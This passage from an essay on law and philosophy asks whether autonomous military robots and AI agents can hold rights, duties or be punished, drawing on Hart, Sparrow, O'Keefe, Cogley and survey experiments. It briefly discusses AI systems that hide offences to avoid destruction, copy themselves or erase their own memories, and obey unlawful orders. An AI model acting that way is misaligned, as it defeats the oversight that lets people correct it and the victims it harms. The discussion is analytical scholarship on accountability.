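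Protections for military dogs have a different basis, which is that dogs can suffer. An army owns its dogs, and the laws of war do not make them combatants or prisoners of war. Yet US military law makes it an offence to abuse an animal, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that allowed people to adopt retired military dogs, which the armed forces had often put down. These protections also benefit people, since adoption pleases handlers and a healthy dog is worth money to the army. But the rule against cruelty would make sense even for a dog that was of no further use to anyone.

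On Kramer's theory, the dog therefore holds a claim not to be beaten. On Hart's theory it holds no claim, because it cannot waive or enforce one, although the duty not to beat it remains. Neither theory would give the dog a privilege to kill, and Skerker and colleagues argue that an army of trained dogs would wrong the soldiers it attacked. A retired robot differs from a retired dog because, as far as anyone knows, the robot is no worse off in a warehouse than in use. A handler who has grown attached to the robot may want to take it home, and the army could agree for the handler's sake.

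The table lists who holds each right in substance separately from who benefits from it, because a statute could name the robot as the holder of almost every right listed.

| Right | Holder in substance | Beneficiary | Is moral standing needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against destruction (claim) | The state that owns the robot | The state | No, unless the protection is for the robot's own sake |
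| Protection against reprogramming (claim) | The state, or investigators after an incident | The state, investigators and victims | No, unless the protection is for the robot's own sake |
| Self-defence (privilege) | The people who use the robot to protect others | The people in danger | Yes, for lethal force to save the robot alone |
| Refusal of unlawful orders (immunity, privilege and claim) | Human soldiers; a robot merely stops | For a robot's refusal, the intended victims and the commander | No, for a built-in refusal |
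| Making contracts (power) | The state, with the robot able to exercise the power for it | The state and its suppliers | No |
| Owning property (claims, privileges and powers) | The state, unless the law creates separate assets | The state, or victims paid from those assets | No |
| Prisoner-of-war status (mainly claims) | Captured human soldiers | The prisoners; for a robot, the state that lost it | Yes, but it is not sufficient |
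| Killing in combat (privilege) | Human members of the armed forces | Those members and their state | No, but on Skerker and colleagues' view the holder must be able to have duties |
| Immunity of an uncrewed state vessel | The state | The state | No |
| Protection of a military dog from cruelty (claim) | The dog, on the interest theory | The dog | Yes |

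## Which duties a robot that is not a moral agent could have

A legislature could impose duties on a robot without granting it any rights. Duties seem to be the easier half of "partial rights and duties", since a duty to spare civilians exists for the civilians' sake and does not require the robot to have interests. But saying that a robot "has a duty" can mean several different things, and present-day robots can have duties in only some of these senses.

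### Three things that having a duty can mean

The laws of war forbid attacks on an ambulance marked with a red cross. A landmine beside a road that no ambulance uses *behaves as the rule requires*, and so does a sentry robot whose software blocks the gun whenever the camera detects the emblem. A soldier who lowers her rifle because she knows the emblem protects the ambulance behaves as the rule requires and also *follows the rule*. If she fires instead, a court martial can convict her, so she is *answerable* for breaking the rule.

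Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, uses the philosopher Paul Boghossian's account of rules to distinguish following a rule from behaving as it requires. On this account, to follow a rule, an agent must accept it and act as it requires, and the acceptance must explain the action and make it rational. For example, Schieman wears shoes while typing, which conforms to an imaginary rule requiring shoes at the computer, but is not following any such rule.

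Moral duties depend on the ability to follow a rule. A tiger that kills a villager has not breached a moral duty, because it could not have recognised one. Likewise, a robot that cannot act on moral reasons has no moral duties, even if it reliably avoids attacking ambulances.

Legal duties require less. Fulfilling one rarely depends on motive, so a man who pays his taxes only because he fears an audit has done his legal duty in full. Some holders of legal duties cannot follow rules at all. A newborn who inherits a house may owe property tax on it, which a guardian pays out of the baby's money. Legal theorists disagree about how much having a legal duty depends on being answerable for breaching it. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined laws as a sovereign's commands backed by the threat of a sanction. On that view, a robot that nobody could sanction would have no legal duties.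 Hart saw laws as social rules, which makes it easier to say that a robot has a duty if officials treat the rule imposing it as valid law.

| | For a moral duty | For a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving as the rule requires | Not needed to have the duty, since people breach duties they have | Not needed to have the duty, but usually enough to fulfil it |
| Being able to follow the rule | Needed | Not always needed, if somebody else can perform the duty |
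| Being answerable for a breach | Normally comes with the duty, unless there is an excuse | Needed in some form, which may be no more than a court's finding |

The newborn is a poor model for duties about killing. A guardian can pay a newborn's tax bill after it arrives, but once a robot has fired on an ambulance, nobody else can fulfil the robot's duty not to attack. A duty about attacks makes sense only if the robot can adjust what it does, or if the duty really belongs to somebody who can control the robot.

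### The argument from "slave morality"

Lin and colleagues explain in a later chapter of the 2008 study why nobody could blame a military robot. They are replying to Sparrow, who thinks that armies may not use autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly answer for their crimes. Their answer is to build robots with a "slave morality". (The phrase is also Nietzsche's, but they use it to mean that the robot has no goals except those that somebody else has given it.)

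Such a robot chooses only the means to its goals. It may learn from experience which routes up a valley are safest, but it cannot decide that the valley is not worth holding. Machine learning does not change this as long as the laws of war and the rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when to use force, are in a part of the program that learning cannot rewrite. A properly programmed robot would therefore disobey only by mistake. Lin and colleagues add the moral premise that nobody can be blamed for following orders they were not free to disobey. The commander is responsible, because the commander was free to decide whether to use the robot and people are responsible for the tools they choose. If the fault was in programming or manufacture and the commander did not know about it, the programmer or manufacturer is responsible instead.

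Lin and colleagues consider the objection that Nazi soldiers also pleaded that they were only following orders. They reply that a human being, even an enslaved one, can disobey no matter how harsh the punishment, but a properly programmed robot cannot.

That claim is more plausible for the software of 2008 than for a robot controlled by an AI model. A trained model has no separate list of goals that engineers can lock. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) similarly argues that trained systems cannot be reduced to fixed rules. Training can make forbidden conduct very unlikely but not impossible. The conclusion about blame still holds, because a robot that departs from its rules because of a quirk in its training has not chosen to disobey for reasons of its own. But a commander can no longer count on the robot being unable to disobey.

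The argument also uses "orders" to mean both a commander's instructions and the robot's programmed rules. Elsewhere in the study, Lin and colleagues say that one advantage of a robot programmed never to violate the laws of war is that it would refuse immoral orders. Such a robot could disobey its commander but not its programmed rules, so it would serve the commander's goals only within limits set by someone else.

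The slave-morality argument is hard to reconcile with the study's forecast of partial duties. In the chapter on law, Lin and colleagues suggest that there could be a case for treating robots as "culpable legal agents" as they become more autonomous. In the chapter on risk, they call the robot a tool and blame the commanding officer for "any crimes his robotic slave chooses to commit". These descriptions conflict, because a tool has no duties and a culpable agent is by definition open to blame. Yet Lin and colleagues seem to think that a robot could be a quasi-person with a slave morality, because they warn that people may press for such robots to become full persons.

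A quasi-agent that is not a moral agent can have duties only if they are legal duties whose breach carries no blame. Lin and colleagues write that without moral agency there can be harm but no guilt, which rules out criminal guilt, but they do not say what kind of duty is left. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* also classes these weapons as tools and divides the blame among human beings, which leaves the robot no duties.

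### Legal actors: duties without rights

A more developed proposal appeared in 2025. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They call such an agent a *legal actor*. To make something a legal actor, the law must attribute actions to the thing itself and must impose duties on it. It does not have to give it any rights. (Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, credit a similar distinction between legal actors and legal persons to a scholar named Novelli, though O'Keefe and colleagues present the term as their own.)

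O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity could have legal duties without rights, because the law already protects many entities that have few duties or none. Their examples of these "quasi-persons" include children, people in a coma, human corpses and rivers, and they cite the 2008 study on children. A legal actor, which has duties without protection, is the reverse of a quasi-person. A child is therefore a poor comparison for a robot meant to have duties and no rights, because a child's legal position is nearly the opposite.

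There are few precedents for duties without rights. The best known is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado offers a less troubling comparison with entities that lack legal personality in Spanish law. An inheritance that no heir has yet accepted, for example, can owe tax, although people have to file the return. So a legal system can assign a duty to something that is not a person.

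O'Keefe and colleagues justify the new category mainly on the grounds that AI agents can reason about law. They accept that we should blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so. Earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read a statute in ordinary language and apply it to a set of facts.

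They also worry about governments replacing officials with AI agents, including in the military. Employees and other representatives have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders. A government that replaced these people would lose that protection unless the AI agents also had to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that obey regardless of the law "AI henchmen".

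O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, adds that telling an AI agent to follow the law is at present like telling a cow to follow it, because no law applies to either. One solution is to treat the agent as breaking the law whenever a human doing the same thing would break it. O'Keefe prefers to give the agent duties of its own, partly because machines may soon act in ways no human could, such as by copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, or by erasing their own memories. A military example would be twenty drones that run copies of one model and share their camera feeds. If one drone's camera shows a white flag and another drone fires, it is hard to say which drone to compare with a human soldier.

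Another difficulty is that many legal duties refer to a state of mind. Killing a prisoner, for example, is a war crime if the killer does it wilfully, and critics may deny that a machine can will anything. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may be largely a plan or disposition to bring something about, which a machine could have without feeling anything. Courts already infer human intentions from outward evidence. They could infer a machine's intentions from its instructions, its training and the reasoning that many models write out before they act, although that reasoning may not reflect what caused the action. If these approaches fail, legislators could write a version of each offence for machines that forbids the act regardless of state of mind.

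That last option reduces the duty to behaving as the rule requires. O'Keefe and colleagues want more than the attitude of the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when the likely consequences of breaking it are bad enough. They prefer what Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting a rule as a standard for one's own conduct. But since it is disputed whether a machine can accept anything, they ask only that designers make AI agents *act like* someone who does. Their legal actor therefore has to conform to rules reliably, including when nobody is watching and when breaking them would help its user, but it need not follow them in Boghossian's sense.

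### Whether the duty is only a design requirement

A sceptic can reply that such a duty really belongs to the people who make and use the machine. O'Keefe and colleagues nearly agree. They want the law to require these people to ensure that their agents follow the law, and they compare this with a speed bump, which slows drivers without the need for punishment.

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two clauses. The first reads, "The robot shall not attack anyone who has surrendered." The second reads, "Nobody may supply or deploy a robot unless it reliably refrains from attacking anyone who has surrendered." If a robot then kills a surrendering soldier, investigators applying the second clause would ask who tested the robot, what the tests showed and why a commander sent it there. The first clause would also let them find that the robot broke the law. But it would have made the robot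 behave better only if somebody had built the robot to obey it, which the second clause already requires.

O'Keefe's arguments do not show that the first clause is needed. The second clause could refer to everything the laws of war require of a human soldier, and could require the robot to be updated when those laws change. If machines need rules that no human could break, legislators can write them as technical standards, as they do for car brakes. O'Keefe also points out that an employer is normally liable for what an employee does only if the employee has committed a wrong, so a robot with duties of its own would fit more easily into that branch of law. That would be convenient, but a statute could instead make the state liable for what its robots do.

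*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that AI agents whose actions have real consequences will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. This is true if it means their behaviour will either match what the law requires of humans or not. That is a good reason to regulate the behaviour, as both clauses do.

The sceptic's reply overlooks the personal duty that is lost when a robot replaces a human soldier. A soldier about to fire on somebody who has surrendered has a duty to stop, in addition to any duty of the commander. With a robot, there may be nobody in a position to stop the attack, since the manufacturer may have finished its work years earlier and the commander may be asleep. O'Keefe and colleagues are right that lawmakers should not let the soldier's duty disappear unnoticed, but assigning it to the robot replaces it only in name. It would be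 better to require a particular person to monitor the attack, with the means to call it off, or to ban the use of the robot where nobody can do so.

### Whom the law binds now

Under current law, AI systems have no legal duties. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes them as property that has no rights or duties and so incurs no direct liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that lawyers instead trace whatever an AI system does back to a legal person, and cites the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about a refund, and the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case suggests that a company could use a machine's duties to avoid its own liability.

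The US military's *Law of War Manual* applies the same principle to weapons, holding that the rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and avoiding excessive civilian harm impose obligations on persons, not weapons. A weapon's software may establish facts, such as whether an object matches a type of target, but the law does not require the weapon to make legal judgements. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced the manual's third update, dated July 2023, which expands the guidance on how people planning and conducting attacks should decide whether a target is lawful.

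According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), autonomous weapons are weapons under the laws of war, and those whose effects users cannot limit as the law requires are prohibited. The ICRC is particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon functions after it is activated. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more favourable to autonomous weapons and argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. Neither position requires the weapon itself to have a duty.

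Some philosophers also start from the premise that artificial agents have neither rights nor duties in any ordinary sense. But in Hohfeld's scheme, a surrendered soldier's claim not to be killed consists in somebody else's duty not to kill him. If the robot that shoots him has no duty, it may seem that nobody violated his claim and he was merely unlucky, like a man struck by lightning. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that boulders and tigers are not bound by morality, so they cannot violate anyone's rights when they kill.

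In most cases, a simpler solution to the puzzle is that the soldier has a claim against the people who sent the robot and the state they serve. A robot differs from lightning because people send it. If everyone involved took proper care, it is harder to say who breached a duty. But that is a problem about human responsibility, and giving the robot a duty it can neither understand nor care about does little to solve it.

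### One duty worked through: sparing an enemy who surrenders

Article 41 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on a person who is out of action. This includes anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as having clearly expressed an intention to surrender, and anyone who is unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

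The attacker first has to perceive the signs of surrender. A soldier may raise his hands, drop his rifle, wave a white cloth or shout. Software can recognise many of these signs in a clear picture, but a battlefield may not provide one. Smoke can hide a man's hands, and a thermal camera, which shows differences in heat, may pick out his body without showing that the cloth he is waving is white. A drone high above will probably not hear him shout. Lin and colleagues accept that telling fighters from people who are wounded or have surrendered is technically complex, but they ask why robots should be held to a higher standard than human soldiers, who also make mistakes. That is a fair question about error rates, but it does not excuse using a robot that cannot detect a common sign of surrender at all.

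The attacker then has to judge what the signs mean. A soldier who runs away is retreating and is still a lawful target. One who walks towards the robot with his hands up may be surrendering or hiding a grenade; pretending to surrender in order to kill is a war crime. If one man in a trench waves a cloth while two others keep shooting, the attacker has to decide whether all three are surrendering.

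Schieman gives three reasons why it is hard for machines to follow the laws of war, and all three apply here. First, the rules vary in how specific they are. "If you see a white flag, hold your fire" is almost a computer command, whereas an instruction to take "all reasonable precautions" covers countless situations. Second, the wording is imprecise, so much depends on what a given community means by "reasonable" or, in this case, "clearly". Third, no rule applies in isolation. A 1907 regulation forbids killing enemies "treacherously", but only someone who knows how lawyers have interpreted it would know that it prohibits assassination. A robot facing a possible surrender would have to apply the rules on feigned surrender, the protection of the wounded and its own rules of engagement together.

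These difficulties have shrunk since Schieman described them. A language model in 2026 can discuss what "reasonable" means and explain how the rule on surrender relates to the rule on feigned surrender. Schieman's concern about learning from examples has held up better. A machine trained on lawful attacks would at best learn a close approximation of the law, and its users could not be sure which rule it had learned. If it had learned to spare people who raise both hands, it would pass every test in which people surrender that way, but could still shoot a man who raises only one hand because his other arm is broken.

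Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that only compliance matters. If machines behaved lawfully without representing the law, everyone in a war might be better off than with human soldiers. This seems right from the surrendering man's point of view, since he needs the robot to hold its fire, whatever its reasons. Whether the robot is following the rule or merely acting in line with it matters mainly as evidence of what it will do in untested cases.

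Finally, the attacker has to act on the judgement. Holding fire is easy for a robot that can wait, but harder for a loitering munition that has begun its dive, unless its designers have given it a way to break off. Somebody must also tell the surrendering man what to do, disarm him, treat his wounds and take him to safety. If unusual conditions of combat prevent the captors from evacuating prisoners, Article 41 requires them to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A munition can do none of this, and most ground robots could do only part of it.

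In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing to its camera. The drone's crew understood the gesture, decided to accept his surrender and dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines. An autonomous robot would have to recognise the possible surrender itself, stop its attack and call for a human. If the enemy had jammed its radio, it would have to keep holding its fire even though no answer came. Designers can build in that response, since waiting endangers only the machine, unless people depend on it for protection.

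The robot could therefore perform part of this duty, but the duty belongs to the state that is fighting and to the people who plan, order and carry out the attack. They have to find out which forms of surrender the robot can recognise, and keep it away from places where people are likely to surrender in ways it would miss. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected, so they need to arrange for somebody to watch for this. If they fail to do these things and the robot therefore fires on a man who is raising his one good arm to surrender, they have breached their duty to him.

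## What can be done when the robot breaches a duty

A legislature might still give the robot a duty of its own. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an incident that would breach it. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft correctly identifies its target and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. If nothing happens to the aircraft afterwards, it is hard to see what difference its duty made.

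### Duties without punishment

Children and states have legal duties, though courts seldom or never punish them for breaches, so Austin's view that there is no legal duty without a sanction is too strict if "sanction" means punishment. In England, a nine-year-old who throws a stone through a neighbour's window can't be prosecuted, because criminal responsibility begins at ten, but the neighbour can in principle sue her, and her parents will probably make her apologise. No court convicted Iraq of a crime for invading Kuwait in 1990, but the United Nations made it pay $52.4 billion in compensation. Article 91 of the first Additional Protocol also makes states liable to pay compensation for breaches of the laws of war.

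In both cases, the breach has a consequence for whoever had the duty, and that consequence depends on the duty. The neighbour could not sue if the girl had been free to break the window. This suggests a better test for robots than whether anyone can punish them. The aircraft has a real duty only if people can respond to the bombing in some way that they could not if the aircraft were merely a defective weapon.

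### Five responses to the bombing

After the bombing, engineers could retrain the software, and the army could withdraw every aircraft that uses it or scrap the one that dropped the bomb. The state could pay the soldiers' families. A court could also try to punish the aircraft.

| Response | Purpose | Who bears the cost | Must the robot have had a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | To make a repetition less likely | The state or the manufacturer | No |
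| Recall | To prevent harm while engineers look for the cause | The state or the manufacturer | No |
| Destruction | To stop this machine from doing more harm | The state, as owner | No |
| Compensation | To make up for the victims' losses | Whoever the law makes liable | No |
| Punishment | To condemn an offence and penalise the offender | The offender | Yes |

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use Hart's definition to distinguish punishment from other unwelcome treatment. Punishment involves pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant. A legal authority must impose it on an actual or supposed offender for breaking a legal rule, and human beings other than the offender must administer it intentionally. A recall does not meet this definition, because a manufacturer can recall a car that has broken no rule. Lin and colleagues similarly describe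 destroying a robot that does harm as a way to prevent further harm, and compare it to measures against animals that harm people.

The difference is easy to miss when officials treat a machine like a suspect. In 2015, Swiss police took into custody the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project whose software spent $100 in bitcoin a week on an online marketplace. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police could have seized a suspicious suitcase in the same way. According to Abbott and Sarch, the authorities later returned the project to its creators with all its purchases except the Ecstasy.

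Punishing a machine also requires deciding who the offender is. Asaro notes that the legal subject might be one running copy of a program or all its copies together. If twenty drones run the same model and one bombs the column, a court would have to decide whether the other nineteen are innocent. An army can recall all twenty without settling this. If the weapon was a loitering munition, it destroyed itself in the attack, leaving nothing to punish, although engineers can still correct the software in the others.

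Punishment is the only response to a breach that requires the robot to have had a duty, so the case for giving robots duties depends largely on whether punishing them makes sense.

### What retribution, reform and deterrence would need

Lin and colleagues argue that the three traditional aims of punishment (retribution, reform and deterrence) all require a moral agent. Retribution is meant to settle wrongdoers' debt to society, reform to change them so that they do not offend again, and deterrence to discourage other people from doing the same thing.

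Retribution requires that the robot be capable of guilt, since nobody owes society a debt for an accident or an act of nature. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft might qualify if it understood that the killing was wrong and chose to kill anyway, but nobody has shown that a present-day robot can do this.

Reform is the aim of punishment that machines come closest to meeting. Lin and colleagues define it as the development or correction of a moral character, and say that anything less is merely fixing a problem. But they allow that machine learning might fulfil some aspects of reform and deterrence. Engineers can already train an AI model on cases of surrender until it responds differently. Convicting the aircraft contributes nothing to this training, whether or not the training changes its character. The engineers need to start as soon as they know what went wrong, and would need to do the same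 work if the aircraft had mistaken the white flags for something else and was not guilty of anything.

Deterrence works only if others see that their choices resemble the offender's and change them to avoid the same penalty. An AI model that plans missions could be told that a court had ordered another aircraft destroyed for killing prisoners, but this would deter it only if it had some motive to avoid destruction. Armies have good reason not to give weapons such a motive, since a robot that does not protect itself can hold its fire even when doing so puts it at risk. A robot with a motive to avoid destruction would also have a reason to hide its offences.

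Lin and colleagues mention in passing that the law usually exempts children and mentally impaired people from punishment because of their limited legal status. This is a problem for the comparison between robots and children, because if quasi-agent status gave robots the same exemption, it would rule out punishment, the only response that could give their duties a point.

### Whether punishment requires suffering

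Sparrow considers several ways people might try to punish an intelligent weapon. The army could dock its wages if it earned any, restrain it physically or through its programming, give electric shocks to its damage sensors, or destroy it. Sparrow grants that these measures might satisfy a psychological need for revenge. But he assumes that, on the most plausible theories, punishment must make the offender suffer.

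Sparrow also thinks that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people find morally compelling. If a grieving relative asked whether the machine had been punished enough, it would not do to reply that its gears were short of oil or that it could not go online to play chess. Suppose an autonomous aircraft is punished for a bombing, and investigators then discover that another aircraft dropped the bomb. If the punishment was real, people would feel that they had seriously wronged the first aircraft and owed it recompense. He argues that a machine that could suffer in this way would be a full moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it into battle in place of a human soldier.

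Hart's definition seems less demanding, because it refers to consequences *normally* considered unpleasant. A homeless man who is glad of a warm cell in January has still been punished, but he is an exception. Prison works as a punishment because most people want to avoid it. With present-day robots, there is no normal case of a machine that minds what happens to it. Sparrow may be wrong that every punished offender must suffer, but a practice in which no offender could suffer would have little in common with punishment. Companies are the most serious counterexample, because the law punishes them although they have no feelings.

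### Why fines work on companies

A Lord Chancellor of England is supposed to have said that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick". The American law professor John Coffee took the title of his 1981 article on corporate punishment from this remark. Lin and colleagues, who draw on the article, point out that courts can fine a company, and can split it up or dissolve it for breaking competition law. Prosecutors can also charge the individuals responsible.

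According to Lin and colleagues, fines work because companies exist to make money. Suppose a court fines a chemical company for polluting a river. The shareholders lose money and complain to the directors, who fear for their jobs and order the plant managers to install better filters. A penalty can change a company's conduct only by influencing decisions like these, so Coffee's article relies on Herbert Simon's work on decision-making in organisations. Coffee warned that fines can fail because the amount needed to deter an offence might exceed everything the company owns. A heavy fine can also put employees who did nothing wrong out of work.

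A robot has no shareholders or directors to pass on the pressure of a fine. Lin and colleagues add that robots have varied purposes, so a court may be unable to penalise them easily or fairly. A sentry robot built to guard a gate would guard it in the same way after a fine. If the law gave the robot a bank account, the state would have to fund it, so the fine would move public money between accounts. The defence ministry might take more care if the money came from its budget, but a court could achieve that by fining the ministry.

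The example of companies weakens Sparrow's argument less than it first appears to, because the people who own and run a company mind losing money when it pays a fine, even though the company itself does not suffer.

### The case for punishing machines

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of punishing AI systems. Abbott and Sarch report his argument that if an AI system meets all the external and internal elements of an offence, there is no reason not to hold it criminally liable. He sees no substantive legal difference between this and holding companies criminally liable. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) describes how he adapts existing penalties, replacing the death penalty with deletion, and fines or community service with work for the public good.

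For Sparrow's aircraft, community service might mean a year of searching for flood survivors. The public would benefit and the army would have one aircraft fewer, but the aircraft would lose nothing. Hallevy's argument shows at most that a court could convict a machine, not that sentencing it would serve the purpose of punishment. Ungless and colleagues note that two other scholars have criticised Hallevy's penalties as poorly thought out, and that the public may not regard deletion as a harm.

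*Robot Criminals* (2019), by the legal scholar Ying Hu, sets three conditions for holding a robot criminally liable. The robot must be able to make nontrivial, morally relevant decisions, it must be able to communicate them to humans, and its users must allow it to act without immediate supervision. Hu argues that labelling such a robot a criminal would censure what it did and could relieve the emotional harm to victims. Its manufacturers, trainers and owners could still be criminally liable themselves.

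The conditions are easier to meet in 2026 than they were in 2019, because language models explain their decisions fluently, though not always accurately. Victims may need an official statement that what happened to them was wrong, as Hu argues, but a court or an inquiry can declare the bombing unlawful without convicting the aircraft, and the state can apologise for it. Experiments can help to show whether a conviction would give victims more relief.

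Abbott and Sarch consider the arguments for the proposal to punish the machine before rejecting it. They concentrate on "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but prosecutors cannot identify anyone who acted culpably. Punishing the machine might express society's condemnation and deter other people. They reject the argument that punishing something is pointless if threats cannot influence it. Jeremy Bentham used this argument against punishing children and the insane, and Hart replied that punishing them might still make other people more likely to obey the law. Similarly, punishing an AI system might make developers and owners more careful.

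Abbott and Sarch also deny that punishing a machine would necessarily breach the principle that nobody should suffer more than they deserve. In their view, legal culpability depends partly on how institutions work and can differ from moral blame. But they find the drawbacks of punishing machines too serious. A conviction could confuse people about what the machine is and harm innocent people connected with it. It could also lead to "rights creep", in which a criminally liable machine comes to seem entitled to rights. They conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for human beings, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits.

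This conclusion is even more persuasive for weapons. Destroying an aircraft would deter its owner only because aircraft are expensive, and an army that expects to lose many in combat may hardly notice losing one more. A penalty imposed directly on the people or institutions at fault could be as large as the offence requires.

### Responsiveness to blame as a design goal

The philosopher Zac Cogley defends punishing a machine like Sparrow's aircraft in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient. He first argues, on engineering grounds, that a useful robot should be able to learn from blame, because robots that work among people will make mistakes and people will criticise and blame them. Through a mechanism Cogley calls "machine guilt", the robot would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, then revise its assessment of similar actions, without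 having to feel anything.

On Cogley's account, such a robot would deserve blame within the area it was trained for, because blame would serve its usual purpose there of marking the act as wrong and getting the robot to acknowledge this. He accepts that treatment which does not harm the robot may not strictly be punishment, so he uses the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that condemns its conduct.

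Cogley then asks why Sparrow wants offenders to suffer. One reason may be that the pain of guilt teaches people to behave better, but it is better if a robot can learn the lesson without pain. Another may be that people enjoy hurting those who have hurt them, but Cogley thinks this wish deserves no respect. Many retributivists would give a third reason, that the guilty deserve to suffer whether or not anyone learns from it or enjoys it. Someone who holds that view will not accept punishment* as a substitute.

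Cogley's more damaging concession is that designers could build robots that revise their assessments as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, so nobody would need to punish* them. That leaves retraining, which does not require the robot to have had a duty. Destroying the robot would teach nothing, and it would erase whatever the robot had learned unless engineers copied that to another machine.

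Responsiveness to blame is also dangerous in a weapon. If anyone's blame could change what the robot is willing to attack, enemy soldiers could accuse it of murder after every lawful attack until it stopped firing. Cogley seems to avoid this by having the robot respond to criticism from "relevant personnel". But then it would learn from its own army and ignore the survivors of the column it bombed, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that punishing* the robot would show the enemy that their lives matter. The army would also have to retest the weapon after each change. It would be safer to collect complaints from everyone, including the enemy, and let engineers decide what the software should learn from them.

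### Experiments on the wish to punish

People may want to punish robots even if doing so is pointless. In 2016 the legal scholar John Danaher argued that some robots could create a *retribution gap*, because people want to punish someone when an agent causes harm, but there may be nobody who deserves it. Danaher feared that people would blame the wrong person, or that manufacturers and users would encourage them to blame the machine. He also thought that repeatedly frustrating the desire to punish could weaken trust in the rule of law.

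Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested whether people would punish machines and whether they expected punishment to work. They recruited 3,315 US residents online and had each read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. In each case, the one that caused the harm was either supervised or completely autonomous. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants rated how much punishment machines deserved at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for humans. The averages for responsibility were 1.48 and 2.34. Participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, with an average of 0.54, compared with 1.92 for humans.

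Participants who read about a machine also rated what punishment would achieve, on a scale from −2 to 2. They doubted that it would serve as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from reoffending (−0.75), but were mildly confident that the machine could reform (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which they would need in order to pay damages. They also opposed giving machines physical independence (−0.55), which Lima and colleagues regard as a precondition for criminal punishment. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, gave similar results.

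In a survey by Lima and colleagues, participants who expected punishment to deter the machine or serve as retribution wanted to punish it more (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28), but belief in reform made no difference (−0.02). These results count against their suggestion that a wish to reform machines may explain much of the wish to punish them. Some participants may have wanted to punish the machine to send a message to its makers, but the survey asked only about deterring the machine itself.

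Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's story, with 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human in half the versions and an AI system in the other half. Participants found the bombing equally wrong in both cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility lower than the human's, by about 0.9 standard deviations, but still above the midpoint on average. They held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human one.

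Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's worry is realistic and that people do blame machines, which Sparrow expected them to baulk at. But they asked about responsibility, not punishment, and a person can think that someone is responsible without wanting them to suffer. They also note that the evidence for Danaher's view that people are natural retributivists is mixed.

People also punish machines even when they lose something by doing so. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly, and participants gave up part of their own share so that the computer would get less, though they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it. PsyPost (2023) reported similar behaviour towards uncooperative bots, and one suggested explanation is that people punish a bot to show other people that they can be trusted. Physical punishment seems less appealing.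 Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) had 20 people try three ways of punishing a robot, one of which was to break its leg. Participants felt uncomfortable and preferred the more abstract methods.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which people judged that machines could do wrong and punished them for it, but felt less satisfied that justice had been done than after punishing a human. Some of these findings held up in further studies, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice. If they are right, Hu's hope of relieving victims' emotional harm looks doubtful.

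Yet punishing a human instead may not satisfy victims either. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, whom Ungless and colleagues cite, argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from anything other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Ungless and colleagues call the possible mismatch between legal punishment and public expectations a "satisfaction gap", and found very little research on how large it might be.

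### What public attitudes can show

People's attitudes are evidence of how they will react to a law. If a court acquits everyone after a massacre and offers no explanation, the public may lose confidence in the court, so a legislature has reason to provide some other official response. The experiments also show how officials might deflect blame. In Lima and colleagues' survey, participants wanted to punish machines described as completely autonomous slightly more than supervised ones. An army that calls its aircraft "fully autonomous" at a press conference may therefore direct some anger away from itself.

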